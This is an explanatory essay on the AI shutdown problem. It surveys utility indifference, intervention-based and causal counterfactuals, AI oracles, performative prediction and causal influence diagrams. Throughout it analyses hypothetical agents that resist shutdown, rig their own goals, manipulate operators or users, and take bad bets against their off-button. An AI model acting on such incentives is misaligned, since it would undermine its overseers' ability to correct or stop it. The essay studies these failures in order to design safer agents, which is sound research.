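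The conditional averages can also change because of what the agent infers from its own survival. Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggest a case in which an agent that resists shutdown and keeps running takes this as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects to make 10 paperclips in a long run. If it had allowed the shutdown and kept running anyway, it would expect only 3. Neutrality then no longer rules out resisting. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and might raise its chance of a long run only from 10% to 10.01%.

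### The cost of not caring

Ignoring the probability of shutdown makes agents reckless even when they aren't trying to manage the news. In an example of Thornley's, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. The agent ignores these chances and steals, because theft earns $1 more than honest work whether or not it is shut down. Its expected earnings are $3, compared with $100 for honest work.

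David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off if you haven't paid, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. To show what an agent can lose by reasoning this way, Thorstad describes one that collects coins on a grid and can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five. If trained to satisfy POST, it presses the button only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

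Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, in which a driver refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car because he would rather have the $10 whether or not someone smashes the windscreen. The driver makes a mistake because he prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the $10 and having a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

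This defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad criticizes its performance, and its users care whether it gets the extra coins. Thorstad calls the loss a "safety tax" and doubts that anyone has shown it to be necessary, since existing arguments don't establish that agents would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. Thornley accepts some loss, arguing that people can shut down a reckless agent and retrain it. For instance, if they teach the agent to value avoiding theft, it will choose the honest dollar. They would have to do the same for each new kind of recklessness they discovered.

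## Is there one mathematical reason for these failures?

Most of these failures have the same mathematical cause. The agent maximises the average of a product, in which one factor depends on which goal or circumstance applies and the other on how well the agent does in that case. An expectation constraint fixes the average of the first factor. But the average of the product also depends on whether the two factors tend to be high together, and the agent can still control that. Economists found the same problem when they studied persuasion, and statisticians found a closely related one in forecasts that change what they predict.

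### The covariance that the constraint leaves free

Suppose an agent will end up with one of several goals. For each goal i, let I_i equal 1 in histories where the agent ends up with that goal and 0 otherwise, and let R_i be the reward a history earns under that goal. Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy as the expected reward under whichever goal the agent ends up with, which is the sum of E[I_i R_i] over all goals.

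The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together. So, with every average taken under the agent's policy:

the sum, over all i, of E[I_i R_i] = the sum, over all i, of (E[I_i] × E[R_i] + Cov(I_i, R_i))

Unbiased updating fixes each E[I_i], so the first part is what the policy would earn from a fixed mixture of the goals. An agent that received only this part would have no reason to interfere with its goal. But unbiased updating does not constrain the covariance, which the agent can raise by arranging to have each goal in the cases where that goal is easy to achieve.

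The chess-playing agent does this when it swaps its goals so that it only has to lose. Suppose its opponent is equally good and no game ends in a draw. Without the swap, white wins half the games whichever goal the agent has, so the covariance is 0. With the swap, white wins exactly when the agent wants it to. The average of the product is 1/2 and the product of the averages is 1/4, so the covariance is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The same holds for black.

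| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward under each reward function | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance for each goal | 0 | 0.25 |
| Value of the policy | 0.5 | 1 |

The swap achieves the largest possible covariance. If a goal has probability p and its reward lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The constraint therefore allows the largest covariance when the agent is most uncertain about its goal, which for a learning agent is usually at the beginning.

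The robot that flips a coin for its own goal gains through timing, because its work matches its goal for eight hours instead of seven. The asteroid case differs in that the agent uses a conditional expectation, which divides the covariance by the probability of the condition:

E[N | no press] = E[N] + Cov(N, no press) / P(no press)

With the arm, this comes to 1 + 0.99/0.01 = 100, although the asteroid is as likely to strike as before.

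Designers can't simply require the covariance to be zero, because honest learning also produces covariance. In the cake-or-death example, an agent that doesn't ask causes three deaths and has an expected utility of 1.5, all from the first part of the sum. If it asks, with both answers equally likely, the first part falls to 1 but the covariances add 1, for a total of 2. The sum doesn't show whether an agent's work fits its goal because it learned what the goal was, as here, or because it rearranged the goals, as the chess player did.

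### A prosecutor who chooses the evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks how far one person can steer another's decisions when both reason correctly and neither lies. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows the design, and the prosecutor must report the outcome to her in full.

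With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a conclusive one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that such a result is right only half the time, but that is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent.

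The judge's beliefs obey the conservation of expected evidence. Her probability of guilt ends up at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, so its average is still 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes's rule fixes only this average, and that any distribution of beliefs that averages to the starting belief can come from some investigation. This investigation doesn't help the judge, who is right about 70 defendants in 100, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing.

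The prosecutor's gain comes from the shape of the graph of his payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there upwards. When he splits her belief of 0.3 into 0 and 0.5, his expected payoff is the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining those two points of the graph, which is 0.6. Splitting a belief raises his expected payoff whenever such a line passes above the graph at that belief. This never happens if the graph is itself a straight line. For example, if the judge set a sentence of ten years multiplied by her belief, and the prosecutor wanted long sentences, he would expect three years whatever he investigated. If the graph curves upwards everywhere, he does best to reveal everything, and if it curves downwards everywhere, to reveal nothing. If the graph bends at all, his expected payoff depends on how the beliefs are spread out as well as on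 their average.

The covariance appears here too. The payoff equals the belief multiplied by the payoff per unit of belief, which is 2 when the belief is 0.5 and 0 when the belief is 0. These two factors average 0.3 and 1.2, and the product of those averages is 0.36. The average payoff is 0.6, and the difference of 0.24 is the covariance.

An agent that learns its own goal is both prosecutor and judge, because it influences the evidence and then acts on it. The household robot expects a payoff of 8 if it is certain of either goal from the start, and 4 if it considers them equally likely. Its expected payoff is therefore a V-shaped function of its belief, and it gains from anything that pushes that belief to either extreme. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor doubles the number of convictions even though the defendant's guilt is settled before the investigation begins. Similarly, an agent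 that cannot influence its goal could still choose what its overseers find out.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, writes this as an expectation constraint:

E[c(x, p) × (y − p)] = 0

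Here x is what the forecaster knows about the case, p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The function c sets how much weight each case gets. If c is always 1, the forecasts only have to match the outcomes on average. Each further choice of c adds another test.

Scoring rules, which reward forecasters according to what happens, usually come with an assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Forecasts of elections, share prices and bank runs can easily violate it.

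Suppose a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces 0.30, most readers stay calm and a run happens 30% of the time. If it announces 0.98, they rush to the bank and a run happens 98% of the time. Both forecasts are calibrated. Suppose also that the system's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. This rule is "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster with no influence on the event does best by reporting exactly what it believes.

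- Announcing 0.30 gives an expected loss of −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 = 0.611.
- Announcing 0.98 gives an expected loss of −0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 = 0.098.

The system does better by causing the run, because the outcome is then easier to predict. Calibration is an even looser constraint than Bayes's rule was in the courtroom. Bayes's rule kept the judge's average belief at 0.3, whereas calibration only ties the forecast to the outcome, and the two can move together.

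*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after publication. Its bank-run example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The paper proves that a strictly proper rule never gives the highest expected score to a fixed point that lies between two others, so it never favours 60%. This is because the expected score of an honest forecast curves upwards as a function of the forecast. The payoff of a prosecutor who would reveal everything has the same shape.

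The best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point. In the bank-run example, the logarithmic score is highest if the forecaster announces about a 97% chance of a run, after which a run happens about 94% of the time. Exaggerating makes the forecast somewhat less accurate, but it also frightens more depositors into withdrawing, which makes the predicted run more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical for a broad class of smooth relationships between forecast and outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in his model.

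How much a better scoring rule can help depends on the number of outcomes. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can bring the best report as close to honest as they like. But this requires a rule whose incentives for accuracy vary enormously, so that a forecaster might have a strong incentive to be accurate near 2/3 and almost none near 1/2. The forecaster would also still prefer one extreme fixed point to the others. With three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

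Another approach changes how the system learns. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, and gives conditions under which repeated retraining leads to one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops all assumptions about how people respond to the forecasts and shows that any algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight settles into a stable mixture of models. Oesterheld and colleagues favour methods of this kind because training holds the outcomes fixed while it adjusts the forecast. The system's forecasts end up honest, but the fixed point it reaches depends on things like where it started rather than on which one scores best, so it could still reach the bank run.

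In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is always 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher ones. A forecaster that chooses at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number can be arbitrarily well calibrated, but its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. If it announced 0 or 1, the error would be 0.01. Perdomo counts this against calibration because people often make predictions to change outcomes, and he thinks a good predictor should steer them. Oesterheld and colleagues regard an incentive to steer as the danger. Either way, calibration doesn't determine which future the forecaster brings about.

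### Accurate models and worse treatment

Hospitals more often judge a prediction model by its discrimination, or how well it ranks patients. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random patient who has the outcome received a higher prediction than a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting half. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can keep or improve its AUC while harming patients.

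They imagine a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to select the patients most likely to survive for six months, and these are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from exactly the patients it was helping. For illustration, suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour and the hospital used to treat everyone.

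| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival overall | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

One patient in ten dies who would have lived, and the model appears to have improved.

A calibration check would have revealed the problem here, because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider hospitals that previously treated everyone or no one. They prove that if the same model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, for every group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference. Such a model does no harm, but it also doesn't help in choosing treatments.

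The hospital will notice the miscalibration only if it checks the original model's predictions against data from after the model's introduction. If it instead retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 30% for patients with fast-growing tumours and be calibrated again, but the hospital still won't treat them. This is a bad performatively stable point. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes directly, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers get the model.

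### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that does nothing except answer questions. It can still affect the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed rewarding it only in cases where its answer has no readers. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs: nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the oracle gets zero reward and its operators switch it off, and only then do people read what it wrote. If F is the quantity in question, o the answer, S a proper scoring rule and I_E an indicator that equals 1 in an erasure, then

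reward = I_E × S(F, o)

This is again an indicator multiplied by a payoff, but the oracle controls much less of it. Chance decides the indicator. And since nobody reads an erased answer, the answer can't change F in the cases that count:

E[F | E, o] = E[F | E]

The oracle therefore does best by answering E[F | E], the expected value if nobody reads the answer. Suppose a bank run has a 20% probability when no forecast appears. If the answer is erased, an answer of 0.20 has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.50, compared with 3.13 for an answer of 0.98, so the oracle has no incentive to cause a self-fulfilling panic.

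Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the correct answer under the design is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased, but not when they were published.

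Users therefore learn what would happen if they didn't have the answer. This is what they need from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acted on them. Such an answer is less useful for predicting the profits of a company whose investors read the forecast.

The design is also limited to questions that the automatic system can check. To find out whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to give the treatment during an erasure. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant in which erasures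 happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

### When fixing an average is enough

The oracle's protection comes from the causal fact that an unread answer changes nothing. An expectation constraint is sometimes enough without such a fact. Suppose an agent's payoff is a + bQ, where Q is the protected quantity and a and b are constants. Its expected payoff is a + bE[Q], which the constraint has already fixed, so the agent has no reason to influence Q. For example, the prosecutor has no reason to influence the judge's belief if the judge sets sentences in proportion to it.

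This result depends on b being constant. Suppose there are two judges, a severe one who multiplies her belief by 15 years and a lenient one who multiplies hers by 5, and the prosecutor must send half his cases to each. The average belief is still 0.3 and the average multiplier is still 10. But if he investigates conclusively and sends all the guilty defendants to the severe judge, the average sentence rises from 3 years to 4.5. He has made the multiplier vary with the belief, and the extra 1.5 years is their covariance. So a constraint that is sufficient when an agent has one means of influence can fail when it gains a second.

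An agent may also have a reason to interfere but do no harm by interfering, if the designers care only about the average. For example, the designers of a canteen with hundreds of robots may need about half of them to cook, but not care which ones. Each robot can then flip a coin to decide whether to cook, without making the canteen worse off.

Designers who do mind can limit the possible covariance by imposing the constraint separately for each relevant fact, as Armstrong's stronger condition does when it rules out the chess swap. In the hospital, calibration exposed the harm because it applied to each group of patients, not just to all of them together. If the designers impose the constraint for every fact that the agent's actions don't change, and those facts determine the goal, then the agent ends up with the same goal whatever it does, in each case and not merely on average. The expectation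 constraint has then become a causal one. But to write that constraint, someone has to know which facts the agent's actions don't change.

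## Does defining indifference by intervention repair it?

An agent with fixed weights on shutdown and normal operation wants to build an arm that presses its shutdown button exactly when the asteroid strikes, because it averages its normal utility N over only the histories without a press. Suppose the agent instead calculates the expected value of N if something from outside held the button up, replacing E[N | no press; a] with E[N | do(no press); a]. This intervention cuts every arrow into the button, including the one from the arm, so the asteroid is 99% likely to strike whether or not the agent builds the arm.

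With the same weights as before, 0.75 on no press and 0.25 on a press, the scores compare as follows.

| | Score when the agent conditions on the button | Score when the agent intervenes on it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13.25 | 13.25 |
| Guard the button | 13.25 | 13.25 |
| Launch the deflector | 80 | 80 |
| Build the arm | 87.5 | 13.25 |

The intervention removes the incentive to manage the news, so the agent now launches the deflector. But it also changes what the agent assumes about everyone else who can reach the button.

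### A die that overrules the button

Jessica Taylor built the intervention into a utility function with an imaginary three-sided die.

- With a very small probability ε, the die lands on "block", and a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down.
- With the same probability ε, it lands on "press", and the mechanism pushes the button down.
- Otherwise it lands on "blank", and the button works normally.

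The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is q × N if the die lands on "block", (1 − q) × S if it lands on "press", and zero if it lands on "blank". Here S is the shutdown utility and q is a weight that the designers choose. The agent therefore maximises

ε × (q × E[N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[S | do(press)])

The device goes back to Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), which suggests tying whatever matters to a chance event the AI can't manipulate, such as a chaotic process or a recorded result that nobody has revealed yet.

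Suppose normal operation is worth 10, tampering with the button lowers that to 9, and q is 1/2. If a shutdown is worth 2, leaving the button alone scores 6ε and tampering scores 5.5ε. If a shutdown is worth 30, the scores are 20ε and 19.5ε. Tampering scores 0.5ε lower in both cases, because the agent can't press a blocked button or hold up a forced one. The designers don't have to match the two utilities or calculate a balancing term.

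Until the button settles, the agent works for the average of N and S. It gathers resources and puts off important decisions, since it will soon know more. If it then sees that the button is up, it works for N, because in the cases that count, the die must have landed on "block". If the button is down, it works for S.

The agent also prepares to be shut down, unlike a balanced agent. On the building site, the balanced agent chose machines that keep running after a press. With the die and the same figures, those machines score −495ε, while machines that stop score 5.95ε. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) calls this design "causal indifference" and says its main advantage over utility balancing is that it avoids subagents that can't be shut down. The paper classifies it as a special case of a path-specific objective, which a later section covers.

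They also prove that a causally indifferent agent obeys every shutdown request if the penalty for disobeying is large enough and obedience is possible. But they have to assume that the agent leaves people able to make the right request. In their counterexample, the agent manipulates the operator because doing so brings extra reward for an unrelated reason, and the operator sometimes fails to request a shutdown that he needs.

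### Bets and bombs

Taylor judged that the design fails because the agent takes bad bets and has a reason to stop people from acting when the button doesn't work.

Suppose somebody offers the agent a bet that pays 3 if the button ends up in the opposite position from the one people chose, and costs 1 otherwise. Both utility functions count the winnings. If the die lands on "block", the agent wins when people wanted a press, and if it lands on "press", the agent wins when they didn't. With q at 1/2, these chances average 1/2 however likely people are to want a press, so the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and accepts. But if ε is one in a million, the button ends up opposite to people's choice only one time in a million, so the agent almost certainly loses.

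To illustrate the second objection, suppose there is a 40% chance that people will try to press the button. If it fails to go down, they will bomb the agent, which reduces N from 10 to 0. N then averages 6 in the cases where the die blocks the button. If the agent first manipulates people into leaving it alone, which lowers N by 1, N is 9. The agent would give up to nearly 4 units of normal utility to prevent a bombing whose real probability is four in ten million. Designers could tell people not to use bombs, but Taylor considered that brittle and unrealistic.

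Both problems arise because the agent's utility is zero in all but two cases in a million. People's wishes determine whether the button goes down in the cases the agent ignores, but not in the two that count. An intervention on the button cuts the causal arrow from the agent's arm to the button, as the designers intended, but it also cuts the arrow from people's wishes to the button. The agent then plans for a world where people press a button that doesn't work and get angry. *The best value indifference method so far*, a post by Armstrong, attributes the problem to treating a forced press and a human press as interchangeable when they are "not really the same".

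Paul Christiano made a similar point in a comment on Armstrong's 2015 post. He argued that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on what people do in extremely improbable cases. If a supposedly reliable button failed, they would probably panic and turn the machine off some other way. He also warned that an agent reasoning from a very unlikely event may start to take strange hypotheses seriously. He preferred events that are reasonably likely.

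A higher ε makes the agent's bets more sensible but the button less reliable. In the example above, the agent actually breaks even only when ε is 1/4, and at that value the die overrides people's decisions half the time.

Armstrong also looked for a method that leaves the agent's beliefs accurate. In *Translation counterfactual*, a press is supposed to give the AI one reward function and no press another, and each is 50% likely. If the AI raises the chance of a press to 75%, it compensates by responding to only two thirds of presses, so it still ends up with the first reward function half the time. It has no reason to make bad bets, but one press in three doesn't change its goal. The method also again fixes only an average, so it doesn't rule out influence that leaves the average unchanged.

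*A shutdown problem proposal* keeps the interventions but splits them between two subagents inside one AI. One maximises normal utility as if the button were held up, and the other maximises shutdown utility as if it were held down. Either can veto any action, and the AI then takes a default action instead. Each is sure how the button will end up, so they agree that whichever is right will take full control once the button's final state is settled. Until then, the shutdown subagent can veto plans that would make a later shutdown go badly.

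A comment on the proposal points out that the first objection still applies, since the AI will bet that the button has nothing to do with the person pressing it. The proposal also concedes that the AI has no reason to keep the button working or to protect its operators. Neither subagent would mind if an action killed the operators as a side effect.

### The robot at the door

Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two repairs on their concert robot, which gives out "18 and over" wristbands and later serves drinks. The robot loses 1 if it asks for ID itself. A human occasionally checks its decision about a wristband, and if the decision was wrong, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1. Later, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. If it maximises the plain sum of these rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, as before.

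A "policy counterfactual" replaces the event X, here that the attendee has a wristband, with an event Y: X would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. After a history h,

P(Y | h) = the sum, over all starting states s, of P(s | h) × P(X | s, default policy)

One reward function then gets weight P(Y | h) and the other gets 1 − P(Y | h). The agent's actions can change what it knows about the starting state but not the state itself, so Y is unriggable. This applies the counterfactual learning process from earlier to a single event.

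Armstrong and O'Rourke choose "always check ID" as the robot's default. Under that policy, people get wristbands exactly when they are old enough, so Y means "old enough". Appearances are right two times in three. Serving someone who looks old enough is therefore worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, serving someone who looks too young is worth −1/3, and an extra wristband changes neither value.

The default can be a bad way to run the door (always checking ID would earn the robot −1 per attendee), but it must correctly determine who should drink. If the default gave everyone a wristband, Y would be 99% likely even for a teenager, and the robot would serve everybody. If it gave nobody a wristband, the robot would refuse adults too.

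A policy counterfactual also takes control away from people in the real world. Suppose a manager removes the wristband of an adult who has had too much to drink. The robot knows he is over 18, so it goes on serving him. For cases where people need the actual event to control the agent, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer the "causal counterfactual". It uses two unriggable events, one standing in for X and the other for its absence, and counts each reward only when its stand-in occurs. The stand-ins must meet three conditions:

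- After any history, a stand-in is no more probable than the lowest probability the agent could give the event it represents.
- Each stand-in is statistically independent of the reward that goes with it.
- After every history, at least one of them is still possible.

The first condition means that once X is certain, the stand-in for its absence is impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then maximises the reward meant for X, and likewise for the absence of X. Taylor's die has the same structure, with "press" and "block" as the stand-ins.

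The robot's stand-ins are "a human checked this person, who had valid ID" and "a human checked this person, who didn't". A drink earns 1 in the first case, loses 1 in the second, and earns 0 if no human checked. The robot can expect the following total rewards from someone who looks too young.

| | Give a wristband | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of rewards | 0.987 | 0 |
| Policy counterfactual | −0.007 | 0 |
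| Causal counterfactual | −0.003 | 0 |

Under both repairs, the robot withholds the wristband. In the causal version, it can expect 1/300 from drinks whether or not it gives the wristband, because a human check also corrects the wristband. Giving one therefore only makes a penalty more likely.

The human check works better than the die because it is an ordinary event, happens one time in a hundred, and gives nobody a reason to fight the robot. But it is still not representative, because wristbands are always right after a check, whereas about a third of the people who look old enough and keep their wristbands are under 18. The robot with the causal counterfactual ignores this, so it would still serve anyone with a wristband if the penalty for serving someone under age were 10 instead of 1. With that penalty, the robot with the policy counterfactual would refuse anyone it was only two-thirds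 sure was old enough.

The stand-ins also have to remain possible. If the robot found out that the human checker had gone home, no drink would have any value to it, and it would have no reason to serve people or to refuse them.

### Ignoring the effect through one channel

Designers may want an agent to ignore only one of the ways its actions affect its utility. Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalises an idea of Chris Olah's. An AI might maximise its reward signal while ignoring any effect through the source code of the program that calculates the reward, so it would gain nothing by rewriting that code.

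Let B be the channel and C the outcome, and suppose the agent chooses its actions with probabilities d. To score an alternative set of probabilities d′, the rule draws two actions. One comes from d and determines B. The other comes from d′ and determines C, with B held at the value it already has:

v(d′) = E[U(C) | do(A′), do(B)], where A′ comes from d′, and B comes from an action drawn from d

The agent may use d only if no alternative scores higher than d. At least one such d always exists, by a standard fixed-point theorem. This requirement is the full version of the rule that the arm passed with conditional expectations. With interventions, the deflector passes and the arm fails. The deflector makes a press 10% likely, and with a press weighted at 10%, the deflector scores 86 and the arm scores 5.9. The arm makes a press 99% likely, but with a press weighted at 99%, the deflector still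 scores higher, by 50.4 to 49.51.

Taylor's own example has four actions, with the shutdown button as the channel.

| Action | What happens to the button | Utility with the button held up | Utility with the button held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | Stays up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Goes down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Goes down, because people react | 10 | 0 |
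| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Stays up | 9 | 0 |

No single action passes. If the agent shuts down immediately, the button stays up, and with the button up it would have done better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes the paperclips, people press the button, and with the button down it would have done better to shut down. In Taylor's solution, the agent chooses between these two actions at random with equal probability. The button is then equally likely to be up or down, and both actions score 5. Pressing the button scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5, so the agent does neither.

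But the agent's real utility is zero every time. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and it has made no paperclips. When it makes 10 paperclips, people press the button and the paperclips add no utility. The score of 5 comes from pairing one action with the button state that results from the other. An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button and get 9. A comment on *Games for factoring out variables* makes the general point that an agent that ignores a channel can do arbitrarily badly compared with one that doesn't.

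In a longer version with ten steps, people press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. The utility is the number of paperclips if they never press it, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if they do. Taylor first thought that the agent could randomize between stopping after seven paperclips and after eight. Commenters found that it would do better to carry on until it saw a press. In their corrected solution, the agent has a 5/9 probability of making paperclips until people press the button and a 4/9 probability of shutting down at once. Its score is 50/9, or about 5.6, but its real expected utility is only 10/9.

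Armstrong suggested a simpler rule in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, in which a separate, fixed set of action probabilities determines the channel. A reply objected that these probabilities may have little to do with what the agent does. For example, if random actions would rarely lead to a press, the agent would be confident that nobody will press the button and wouldn't bother to look at it. A later comment added that the rule is vulnerable to the lottery trick because it still conditions on the button.

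Intervening on the channel avoids that trick but makes the agent ignore warnings. In an example from the comments on Taylor's post, the agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button then goes down if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button goes down, a staple is worth 2 if it stays up, and anything else is worth nothing. The agent should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5. But it reasons as if an intervention will set the button regardless of the coin, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5.

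One commenter thought this was correct, since the coin matters only through the channel the agent is supposed to ignore. Another replied that designers want more from a shutdown button. If people seem about to press it, the agent should start limiting the damage, without trying to change their minds. According to the second commenter, Taylor knew of a rule that would do this, but it wasn't reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using the rule would have reason to replace it.

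## How do causal influence diagrams show what an agent has reason to control?

An intervention on the shutdown button removes every arrow into the button, including arrows that designers want to keep. To choose which arrows to remove, they need to know the routes by which an agent's actions affect its utility. A causal influence diagram shows these routes, using squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its utility and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the variable at the arrow's start may influence the one at its end. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it makes that decision. No arrows leave a diamond, and the arrows never form a loop.

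### The model behind the diagram

The diagram shows which variables may depend on which, but not how. A structural causal influence model adds a function for each variable except the decisions. Each function calculates its variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and a separate random input. The random inputs are independent of one another and are the only source of chance in the model. The agent supplies the function for a decision by choosing a policy.

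*Agent Incentives* uses the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The posts also change the user's opinions:

posts → clicks, and posts → opinions → clicks

Suppose the system can show a user ten calm posts or ten angry ones. She starts out moderate and stays that way if she sees calm posts, but angry posts make her angry.

| | Clicks on calm posts | Clicks on angry posts |
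|---|---|---|
| Moderate user | 5 | 4 |
| Angry user | 3 | 8 |

The system shows angry posts because they get 8 clicks, while calm posts get 5. The model can also separate the effect of the posts from the effect of the user's changed opinions. If the user saw the angry posts but had the opinions she would have had after calm ones, she would click only 4 times.

This calculation involves two different decisions for the same user, so it needs the functions as well as the probabilities. The two models of the chess player's coin, for example, had the same probabilities and differed only in their functions.

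### When an agent has a reason to control something

Let X be any variable in the model and U the agent's utility. X_d is the value X would have if the agent made decision d. U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

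where o is what the agent has observed. In the example, the two sides are 4 and 8, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

Agents have this incentive only over things they can influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even when it can't make this happen. Similarly, the user's original opinions affect her clicks, but the system can't change those opinions because they come before the posts. The definition also excludes side effects, which a later section covers. If the angry posts ruin the user's evening without affecting her clicks, the system has no instrumental control incentive over her evening.

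*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with those arrows has it.

The test is sound, meaning it never rules out an incentive that exists. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path runs from X to the utility, then changing X doesn't change the utility. In both cases, replacing X with X_d makes no difference.

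The test is also complete, meaning that no other test based only on the diagram could rule out more. Suppose a path runs from the decision through X to the utility. We can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the decision stayed at 1 but X had the value it would have had after a decision of 0, that 0 would be copied along the rest of the path and the utility would be 0. So the incentive exists in at least one model with these arrows.

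A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. A diagram can have an arrow from opinions to clicks even if the user clicks the same way whatever her opinions. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It would look the same if an angry user clicked on an average of 5.1 angry posts instead of 8, which would be barely enough to give the system an incentive to make her angry.

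The diagram also doesn't show which way the system has reason to push the user's opinions. If an angry user clicked only once, whatever she saw, the system would show calm posts and get 5 clicks. The same posts would get only 1 click if she had the opinions that angry posts produce. The system would therefore still have an instrumental control incentive over her opinions, but it would be an incentive to keep her moderate.

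### A recommender that gains nothing by changing its users

The system can't avoid influencing the user's opinions, because that arrow represents a fact about people. But designers can change what the system maximises. In the redesign in *Agent Incentives*, a separate model of the user's original opinions predicts how often she would click on each post, and the system maximises the predicted clicks:

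posts → predicted clicks, and original opinions → model → predicted clicks

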